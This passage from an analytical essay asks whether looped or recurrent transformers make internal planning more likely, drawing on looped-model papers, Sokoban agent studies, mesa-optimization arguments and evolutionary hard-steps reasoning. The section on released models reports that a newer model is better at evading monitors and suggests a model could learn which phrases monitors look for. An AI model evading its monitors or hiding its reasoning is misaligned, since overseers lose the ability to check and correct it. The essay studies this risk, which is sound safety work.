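Loops may also make planning easier to learn. An ordinary transformer that traces a path link by link has to learn the tracing operation separately in each layer that uses it, because every layer has its own weights, while a looped transformer has to learn it only once.

If each of eight steps has ten candidate operations, training an ordinary network means searching among 100 million combinations, by Bachmann and Nagarajan's way of counting. A looped network uses the same operation at every step, so training it means searching among only ten. That operation may be harder to find, though, because it has to work at the start, middle and end of a chain. Sharing weights should still favour any method that repeats the same step, as most search methods do.

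In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, looped 12 times, to add lists of numbers. It did almost as well as an ordinary transformer with 12 separate layers, while a single layer without loops failed almost completely. In language models with about a billion weights or fewer, loops helped much more with mathematics and reasoning than with recalling facts. That makes sense if storing facts takes weights, since a loop adds steps but no weights.

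Sharing weights makes a network harder to train. If the shared block enlarges a small error by 10 percent each time it runs, the error is $1.1^{32}$, or about 21, times as large after 32 repetitions. If the block instead shrinks every signal by 10 percent, only about 3 percent of the signal remains. In an ordinary network, the next layer can compensate for these effects, but a looped network applies the same block again.

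Geiping and colleagues had two failed runs before their model trained properly. In one, the states for different tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous repetition, so the repetitions had no effect. The successful model solved almost no school mathematics problems with one repetition and improved up to about 32, the average number used in training. Increasing the number from 32 to 64 helped little.

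Later in 2025, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained a family of looped models called Ouro on much more text. The researchers started with eight loops but reduced this to four because training was unstable. The finished models got worse when run with more loops than they were trained with. They stored about as many facts per weight as ordinary models but were better at combining them, which agrees with Saunshi and colleagues' findings.

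Loops in trained models are useful, but these models can't usefully run them for as long as a problem requires. A planner with a general search step should be able to keep searching when it gets more time. Ouro became worse after its fourth loop, which suggests that it had learned a procedure for four loops rather than a step it could repeat indefinitely.

### What latent feedback has achieved

Coconut appears to show that latent steps help a model search, but its comparison runs make the result much harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on logic puzzles that amount to finding a path through a network of linked concepts. They first taught the model to write its reasoning, then replaced the written steps with latent ones, one stage at a time. The model solved 97 percent of the puzzles with latent steps, against 77.5 percent with written reasoning.

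| Training method | Path puzzles, percent correct | School mathematics, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Written steps | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Latent steps, introduced gradually | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Latent steps, without the gradual training | 76.1 | 14.4 |
| Filler tokens, introduced gradually | 96.6 | 24.1 |

The model did about as well on the puzzles with filler tokens, which add no serial depth, as with latent steps. The gradual training made the difference there, just as easier puzzles and step-by-step training helped Xu and colleagues' models. Without gradual training, Coconut did no better than a model that answered at once, even though it had all the depth it needed, so this failure was a discovery limit. Even the weakest models had learned something, since guessing between the two possible answers to each puzzle would score only 50 percent. In mathematics,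 the model scored ten percentage points higher with latent steps than with filler, so the recurrence probably did help there.

Wang and colleagues tested the full-bandwidth transformer at a larger scale, training versions with a billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. Training the recurrence directly would require processing tokens one after another, losing the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. They avoided this by running the whole text through the network two or three times, processing all the tokens in parallel each time. Each run after the first adds the previous run's last-layer states, shifted one place to the right, to the input.

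For the first three quarters of training, the model made only ordinary single passes. When two-pass batches were then mixed in, it worked for the number of passes it had trained on but became unstable beyond that. Replacing 3 percent of all batches with three-pass batches kept it stable even through 1,000 passes. The researchers don't know why three passes are enough.

After instruction training, the version that had seen the most three-pass batches solved 70.7 percent of GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, with feedback on during writing and 68.1 percent with it off. Running the prompt through the network a second time raised the score to 73.1 percent. An ordinary transformer trained on two and a half times as many tokens scored 70.1 percent. On harder mathematics, feedback helped consistently only after instruction training. Before that stage, the model also tended to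 write shorter solutions with feedback than without, so it may have done some of the working in its activations instead of in the text.

Another of their experiments suggests that very little of this computation needed a long chain of sequential steps. Wang and colleagues had the model write four solutions averaging 420 tokens, carrying its state from each token to the next. They then tried to recreate the model's stored activations from the text alone, using a few parallel passes. After three passes, the activations were off by about 1.2 percent, close to the 1 percent error from rounding, and they predicted the same next token 99.88 percent of the time.

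In three passes, a last-layer state can travel at most two tokens to the right, so three passes should have missed any computation the model carried across hundreds of tokens in its hidden state. The design permits an opaque chain of 420 passes here, but apart from what was in the text, a chain of about three passes accounts for nearly everything the model did. This is an inference from four solutions by one small model. The training may explain why the chain was so short, since no batch rewarded a longer hidden chain.

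The last layer may also be the wrong place to take the state from. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, tried each block of two models as the source and got the best predictions from a deep block below the top one, perhaps because the top block specialises in choosing the next token. They designed a model in which every layer can read the previous token's results from its own level and all the levels above. It beat the full-bandwidth transformer at three sizes. The largest version, with 4 billion weights, averaged 47.0 percent accuracy on 17 tests, compared with 45.1 percent for an ordinary transformer. They trained it with two passes, so its training rewarded even shorter hidden chains.

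These gains are worth having for almost no extra overhead, but they are in ordinary language tasks, where better access to the previous token's processed state could produce them without any planning.

### Agents that push boxes

A set of experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban is the closest equivalent, for internal planning, to changing an animal's development and seeing whether a missing trait appears. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a level impossible.

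In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to play Sokoban levels with four boxes on a ten-by-ten board. The networks learned only from rewards, which included a small penalty for every move, and had no search program or simulator in which to try out moves. The main network had three recurrent layers that it ran three times before each move. It also kept its state between moves, so its chain of computation could continue throughout the game.

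For comparison, Guez and colleagues trained feed-forward networks, which process the board through a fixed stack of layers and start afresh on every move. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their recurrent network had 1.29 million weights and solved about 99 percent of ordinary levels. Their feed-forward network, with more than twice as many weights, came within a few percentage points of that but fell further behind on harder levels.

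Recurrence therefore helped most on levels that required more foresight, as we would expect if a lack of serial depth had limited the feed-forward network. But the feed-forward network still played very well, and we can't tell from its score whether it planned within its fixed layers or relied on good heuristics. The two networks also differed in more than recurrence, so this comparison is less controlled than adding layers to an otherwise identical transformer.

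Both groups also made the agent stand still at the start of a level while the recurrent network kept running. Six idle moves add 54 layers of computation, since the network runs three layers three times per move. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, the delay raised success on the harder levels by about five percentage points, and longer delays did not help further. The board does not change while the agent waits, so a feed-forward network would repeat the same computation and gain nothing.

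Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles before it started on a level, although every move slightly reduced its reward. When they gave it idle moves first, it circled much less. Apparently the network had learned to delay its first push while it worked on the problem. Because training rewarded only solving levels quickly, this is unusually direct evidence that the extra serial steps were worth the lost reward.

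Extra time might have helped for some other reason, such as letting the network's state settle. To check, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked inside the network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations for each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions for all squares form a map of the agent's upcoming moves.

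While the agent stood still, the map became more accurate with each repetition. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met. When a route turned out not to work, the network often replaced it with another. Bush and colleagues also used the directions their probes had found to change the activations so that the map showed a longer route in place of a shorter one. The agent then usually took the longer route, which is evidence that the map affects the agent's moves and isn't just a by-product.

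During training, the maps appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time, which links the plans to the serial computation.

A later study by Taufeeque and colleagues traced how some of the weights do this. Certain connections extend a planned route by one square each time the network runs, so the network can reuse the same weights for the next square. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, so an alternative can take over. In their 2024 work, Taufeeque and colleagues had also modified the network to accept boards larger than ten by ten, and it solved some large and difficult levels unlike any in its training. A network that had memorized a separate procedure for each route length would have had trouble with those levels.

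This network plans internally in the sense used here, because it compares possible routes in its activations before it moves, and it learned to do this from rewards alone. But the conditions were favourable. Mistakes in Sokoban have severe consequences, the whole board is visible, and the network's layout matches the board square by square. Many ordinary levels also need little foresight, and the network can learn from them the step that harder levels repeat. A language model does not start with this spatial layout, and predicting most words requires no search.

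### Recurrence in released models

In September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique in the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra would make the model reveal less of its reasoning. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) described the technique as a looped transformer in part of the model. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that The Information had compared the technique with the design by Geiping and colleagues.

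OpenAI's own statements are narrower. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the figure mentioned earlier, a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn reports that Pachocki also promised more detail on the architecture later, and that he and his colleagues said OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. The number of loops is unknown. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four, assuming the network has fewer separate layers than GPT-4.

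If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's loops make little difference to what it could plan in one pass. A deep ordinary transformer could have the same serial depth, and doubling the layers would let a planner look at most about twice as far ahead in an uncertain world. But the comparison with GPT-4 may understate the change. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* points out that the models OpenAI released just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

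Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, raised a different concern, that the developer of a looped model might be able to increase the number of loops later with little or no retraining. Pachocki's statement gives the depth of the current models, but not how well they would work with more loops. Research on smaller models doesn't settle the question for Astra, because Geiping and colleagues' model could run twice its usual number of loops, while Ouro got worse beyond four.

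OpenAI's safety report says Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* considers greater depth a possible cause but not an established one. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. In October, *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* again described a change that lets OpenAI's models think longer before each token. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests. A model could improve at this without greater depth, for instance by learning which phrases a monitor looks for.

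Other companies have released recurrent designs with more public detail. According to Xiong and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for each token. Google's DiffusionGemma is harder to classify because it passes both a readable draft and a set of continuous activations from round to round. If it passed only the drafts, its opaque serial depth would be that of a single round, however many rounds there were. Because it also passes the activations, its depth depends on whether people can interpret them.

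This is why the upper bound given earlier was either 28.6 or 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model. Researchers at Google could often work out what the activations represented. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* nevertheless classes the model as high-depth, because training never tied those activations to human language. It also doubts that such decoding will work as well on larger models. What the model can plan depends only on the total number of serial steps, which is the same under either count.

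## Once the depth limit is gone, what else keeps training from producing internal planners?

Without a depth limit, a network can compute longer plans in its activations, but training still has to find a planner and keep it. Training often fails to find one when a partial planner earns no reward. It may also settle on heuristics or written plans that score just as well. For plans only a few steps long, these barriers probably already matter more than depth.

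### Conditions that favour search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described conditions that make training more or less likely to produce a mesa-optimizer. They argued from theory rather than experiment because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those available then. Most of the arguments apply to any network that searches among options, so they cover internal planning too.

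Their main argument is about varied tasks. Good performance requires selecting a good policy from many, and they measure this selection in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so ten bits narrow about a thousand policies to one. Training can do the selection in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can do it by searching while it runs.

Suppose an environment contains $N$ different situations and each needs its own policy. Training has to spread its tuning over all of them, whereas a network that searches can put its whole effort into the situation it is in. If training has $P$ bits to spend, and it costs $f(x)$ of them to build a network that can search with $x$ bits, then each situation receives

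$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x)$ is $5x^2$. With 10 situations, the best choice of $x$ is 1, and search raises the total only from 100 bits to 100.5. With 100 situations, the best choice is 10, and search raises the total from 10 bits to 15.

A depth limit caps $x$. If the layers have room for only 2 bits of search, the cap changes nothing with 10 situations, but with 100 it lowers the total from 15 bits to 11.8. In this model, lifting the limit increases search only in environments varied enough that training would otherwise have exceeded the cap.

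Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One is that building a searcher takes about the same amount of training for any environment. Critics doubt this, because search problems that are hard in general can be easy when they have a special structure. Finding the longest route, for example, is very hard on most maps but easy on a map whose one-way links never lead back to an earlier place. An efficient searcher therefore needs knowledge of its environment, which training has to supply.

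The table lists the conditions most relevant to planning. The last column is an inference from how transformers work.

| Condition | Expected effect on internal search | Does a depth limit change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | Favours it | Only by capping how much search fits |
| Wide range of possible algorithms | Favours it | Yes |
| Memory for intermediate results | Favours it | Yes, since recurrence adds both memory and steps |
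| Bias towards short descriptions | Favours it | Partly |
| Penalty on running time | Disfavours it | Partly, since a fixed number of layers is a strict time limit |
| Gradual path of improvement to a searcher | Favours it | No |
| Search program built in by engineers | Disfavours it | No |

The bias towards short descriptions favours search because a search rule can be much shorter than the behaviour it produces. For example, a general method for solving mazes takes up less space than a turn-by-turn list for one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a strong enough bias could produce a maze solver even if training used only one maze. A looped transformer can store such a method more compactly than an ordinary transformer because its repetitions share weights.

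They also conjecture that the shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, because working out answers in advance saves time. If they are right, a network with barely enough layers for a task would tend to rely on heuristics. They present this as speculation, and path doubling gives some reason to doubt it, because it compares routes and nobody knows a much shallower way to find the best one.

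### Functions and procedures

An early version of the paper called the range of algorithms possible for a network its "algorithmic range". One commenter asked how this differed from expressivity. The paper had argued that recurrent networks were more likely to become mesa-optimizers because their range was wider. The commenter thought this was better called an inductive bias, meaning a tendency of training to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues agreed that the two ideas were nearly the same and changed the term to "model capacity".

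The new term makes a counterexample from the commenter more pressing. A large enough lookup table has enormous capacity, but it can never be a mesa-optimizer because it only looks up stored answers. Planning therefore depends on the procedure a network uses as well as its capacity.

A depth limit restricts which functions a network can compute and affects which procedures it uses to compute them, and adding loops changes both. If a looped network plans and a shallower one does not, the shallower network may have been unable to produce the same behaviour, or it may have produced it through habits rather than planning.

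### Rewards without partial credit

Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can reach a planner only if nearly every step improves performance. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. They point out that a search algorithm may not help until a large part of it is in place. For example, a network that predicts the outcomes of several actions but cannot compare them will choose no better than before.

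The path-finding puzzle used by Xu and colleagues shows how severe this can be. Its difficulty came from the number of steps, not the size of the map. Models failed on maps with two branches of six points each (13 points in total), but some of the same models solved maps with ten branches of three points each (31 in total).

Other tasks may reward a partly developed planner more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that proving theorems and writing code often provide clues that could help training get past this barrier. They regard their puzzle as a lower bound on difficulty, because it is simple and has no misleading shortcuts. But it is unusually hard in one respect, because tracing half the path brings no reward. In chess, by contrast, players who look one move ahead win more often than those who don't look ahead, and looking two moves ahead is better still.

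Engineers can also add easier tasks deliberately, as they did with the mixed puzzles, and the easier Sokoban levels probably helped in the same way. A lack of partial credit is therefore a serious barrier to finding planners on some tasks, but training can probably still find them on others.

### Heuristics that score as well as search

A network doesn't need to search if simple rules give the right answer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, where a short list of rules is enough for perfect play. They also noted that developers of most models spent far more compute on training than on running them, which favours doing the work during training. That balance has since shifted, because many models now write long chains of thought before they answer.

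Chess and Go have too many positions for a network to learn a separate response to each. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the best programs for these games combined a network with hand-written search. They argue that a network trained to play chess well without hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like search itself. A commenter disagreed and expected that a big enough network with enough training could play well using only heuristics.

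Another commenter replied with a game in which heuristics seem useless. In its simplest version, the player starts with a random string of characters and makes ten moves. On each move, the player adds an A or a B, and a computer replaces the string with its hash, a scrambled version that nobody knows how to predict without computing it. The player wins if the final hash begins with a 1.

A player who never looks ahead wins half the time. A player who computes both possible results of the last move loses only if both begin with 0, so wins three quarters of the time. Looking $k$ moves ahead wins with probability

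$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{2^k},$$

which is 15/16 for two moves and 255/256 for three. The game rewards even a little planning, and each extra move helps. (It is a thought experiment, since computing a hash takes a long chain of steps, and a network might run out of layers before it could compare any.)

Few real tasks are this resistant to heuristics. The commenter who defended heuristics accepted the example and limited the claim to realistic tasks, but could not define them. Search also requires good predictions of what each action will do and how valuable the result will be. A network that predicts badly may do better by following habits. Heuristics are therefore most likely to displace planning where situations repeat or consequences are hard to predict, and least likely to do so in new situations with known rules.

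### The cost of extra steps

Hubinger and colleagues expect any penalty on running time to favour heuristics over search, because search takes time. An ordinary transformer imposes almost no such penalty below its depth limit. All its layers run for every token, so a search that fits into them takes no extra time, although it does use weights that could have stored facts or habits instead.

Each repetition of a loop requires more compute in both training and use. Running a whole network three times roughly triples the compute per token. Developers will stop adding loops once the improvement no longer justifies the extra compute, and this could happen well before the network has enough steps for long plans.

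However, developers already pay for serial steps when a model reasons in text. A model that writes 900 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer makes 1,000 passes. If looping three times per token let it reason in 200 tokens, it would write only 300 tokens at three passes each, or 900 passes. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether loops can replace so much text, but extra internal steps could save money overall. The Sokoban agents also learned to use moves for thinking, although every move reduced their reward.

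### Plans on paper

A language model that plans well in writing gains less from planning in its activations. If written plans solve 90 percent of its training tasks, internal planning can add at most 10 percentage points. Xu and colleagues suggest that if the limit they found holds beyond their puzzle, models may have to write complex reasoning down. Even without a depth limit, a model might keep writing its plans because it learned to do so first.

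Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about search programs that engineers add to a network. The more search the program does, the less the network gains from doing its own. But training a network to predict the results of a search can reward it for searching internally, as it probably did with the chess network. Training a language model to reach the same answers with less text would likewise reward it for moving some of its planning into activations.

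Xu and colleagues did this on a small scale by removing written steps one at a time. They note that such methods require knowing in advance which steps the model should take internally, and that developers do not usually train the most capable models this way. A general penalty for long answers would not require that knowledge, but it might just lead to worse plans or better heuristics.

Language models may also have a reason of their own to learn planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people, who often plan, could require a process similar to human judgement, and that a network could reuse this process for its own choices. This argument is speculative, and a network can often predict the next words of a plan without working out the plan itself. Another commenter pointed out that a network using a planner to make predictions contains an optimizer but is not necessarily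 one as a whole.

### How much does lifting the limit change?

The chance that training yields a planner is the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{planner}) = P(\text{expressible}) \times P(\text{discovered} \mid \text{expressible}) \times P(\text{retained} \mid \text{discovered}).$$

These factors correspond to $b$, $d$ and $s$ in the earlier formula for animal lineages. Whether a particular architecture can express a particular kind of plan is a mathematical fact, so the first factor represents either someone's uncertainty about that fact or the share of many tasks for which the architecture can express the plan. "Retained" means training keeps the planner once it has found one.

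Lifting the depth limit raises the first factor to 1, or close to it. The following numbers are invented.

| Main barrier | Expressible | Discovered | Retained | Chance with the limit | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.72 |
| Discovery | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.036 | 0.04 |
| Depth and discovery | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

Lifting the depth limit takes a planner from unlikely to likely if depth was the main barrier, but changes almost nothing if discovery was. If both were barriers, the chance rises tenfold, to only 4 percent. Lifting the limit cannot raise the chance above the product of the other two factors, however low the first factor was.

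The first factor depends heavily on plan length. Large models can trace eight links in the path-finding puzzle after training on shorter paths, so the factor is already near 1 for plans of that kind and length. It is probably near 0 for looking hundreds of steps ahead in an uncertain world in a single pass. Recurrence could make a large difference there, if training can find such plans at all.

Changing the architecture may also change the other two factors. In the last row, if sharing weights between loops raised the chance of discovery from 0.05 to 0.2, the chance of a planner would be 0.16 instead of 0.04. But the plans that require a recurrent network are the long ones, which may be harder to discover. Training may also be less likely to retain an internal planner if the model already plans well in writing. An estimate that sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the others unchanged could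 therefore be too high or too low.

### Carter's argument about hard steps

The same three factors bear on the claim that planning was a hard step for evolution. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, used a coincidence in timing to infer that there were hard steps. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Biology and the physics of stars are largely unrelated, so these times could easily have differed by a factor of a million.

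If civilizations usually developed in much less time than their stars last, ours should have appeared much earlier. Carter thought it unlikely that the usual time happened to be close to the lifetime of the Sun, so he concluded that civilizations usually need far longer to develop than their stars last. Almost no planets would then produce a civilization, but observers would exist only on the exceptions, where civilizations would tend to appear late.

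If $n$ hard steps have to happen in order before a deadline $T$, then among the planets that succeed, the share that have done so by time $t$ is about

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

Carter estimated one or two hard steps by assuming that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burns steadily. By later estimates, Earth will stay habitable for only another billion years or so, which allows for more hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom report the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that, with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, only 21 percent of successful planets would have succeeded as early as Earth did. With dozens of hard steps, Earth's timing would be very surprising.

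Mills and colleagues propose an alternative with no hard steps, in which humans appeared late because the environment was unsuitable until late. Oxygen, for example, took a very long time to build up in the atmosphere. The important transitions could have been likely once conditions allowed them.

They also question treating an event as improbable because it seems to have happened only once. Early successes may have taken over the available habitats and prevented later ones, or other lineages may have made the same transition and died out. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago. Biologists long thought the first case was the only one. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000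 species of land plants, and if those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter's model. The Overcoming Bias post *Life Without Hard Steps?* describes the disagreement as one between different kinds of step. In Carter's model, a step happens when one of many random trials succeeds, while Mills and colleagues rely on steps that wait for the right conditions or simply take a long time. A step that depends on luck resembles a discovery limit. A step that waits for conditions is more like an expressivity limit, because more trials don't help until the conditions change.

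### Does the difficulty carry over to networks?

Planning probably wasn't a hard step in evolution, since it seems to have evolved more than once. If it was, whether it would also be hard for training to produce depends on what made it hard for evolution.

Perhaps planning is rare among animals because development could seldom build the brain circuits it requires. That difficulty need not carry over to networks, because engineers choose how to build them. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about energy. Evolution may have put much of its effort into the molecules that power cells, but computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent those molecules. An engineer can likewise add a recurrent connection without waiting for a mutation. Designed networks can have construction limits too, including a fixed number of layers, but the rarity of planning among animals is no evidence about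 those limits, because animal brains were already recurrent.

Another possibility is that development could build planners, but selection never reached them because the intermediate forms brought too little benefit. Gradient descent also depends on small improvements, so it could partly share this difficulty. Engineers can reduce the difficulty by providing what Shulman and Bostrom call a "smooth progression of increasingly difficult intelligence tests". Natural selection had no such series, and much of it acted on traits other than intelligence, such as those involved in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.

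In nature, changing conditions kept altering which traits were useful. Carter estimated that evolution took tens of thousands of times longer to produce humans than it would have if strong selection had always pushed towards that outcome. But his calculation assumes that each change brings some advantage, and the intermediate forms of a planner may bring none.

In one way, evolution may have been more likely than training to produce planners. It selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this favours compact methods such as search. Carter estimates that a mammal's genome holds at most about $10^{10}$ bits. A network with 27 billion weights of 16 bits each stores about $4 \times 10^{11}$ bits, and training adjusts them directly, so compactness matters less.

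The Sokoban networks learned to plan with little more than a million weights, so training did not need anything like evolution's resources, at least for simple planning. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating evolution's search by simulating a billion years of animal brains in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform $10^{16}$. They thought engineers could avoid much of this work but could not say how much.

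Planning may also be rare in animals because its benefits seldom outweighed its drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom mention that, besides using more energy, better brains can take longer to mature, and that animals in dangerous environments have less time to benefit from learning. If so, the rarity of planning in animals is weak evidence about whether it will develop in a network whose training rewards good plans directly.

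### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test this most directly in networks. They could choose a task and an architecture for which some setting of the weights is known to produce planning, whether it was set by hand or found through graded training. They could then train many new copies on the final reward alone. If these copies failed to plan, the problem would be discovering such weights. If no version of the network could plan even with graded training, but planners appeared once researchers added loops and changed nothing else, depth would be the likelier explanation. In both cases, researchers would need to examine the activations, since heuristics can produce the same scores as planning.

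For animals, it would help to know whether planners share some feature of brain development that most other lineages lack. Suppose 4 of 200 lineages plan. If only 5 lineages have the feature, including all 4 planners, then $b$ is 0.025 and the product of $d$ and $s$ is 0.8. If all 200 have it, $b$ could be 1, which would make the product of $d$ and $s$ 0.02. The overall share is 2 percent in both cases, but only the first pattern suggests a limit of construction. Biologists would still have to rule out that planning evolved first and then favoured the feature.

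Timing could also help. If several lineages began to plan soon after the same change in their brains or environment, that change probably made planning possible, but luck or weak selection would be a more likely explanation if they began at scattered times long afterward.

Humans and octopuses both evolved complex learning and tool use, although their last common ancestor, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Shulman suggests in a set of slides that intelligence may have been easy to evolve from there, but that the ancestor's nervous system may have been an unusually lucky design that was easy to extend. Studying more of its descendants cannot rule this out, because they all inherited the same design. Artificial networks did not inherit it, although their designers borrowed some ideas from brains. If training produced planners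 in several very different architectures, that would be evidence that planning does not depend on such a lucky start.
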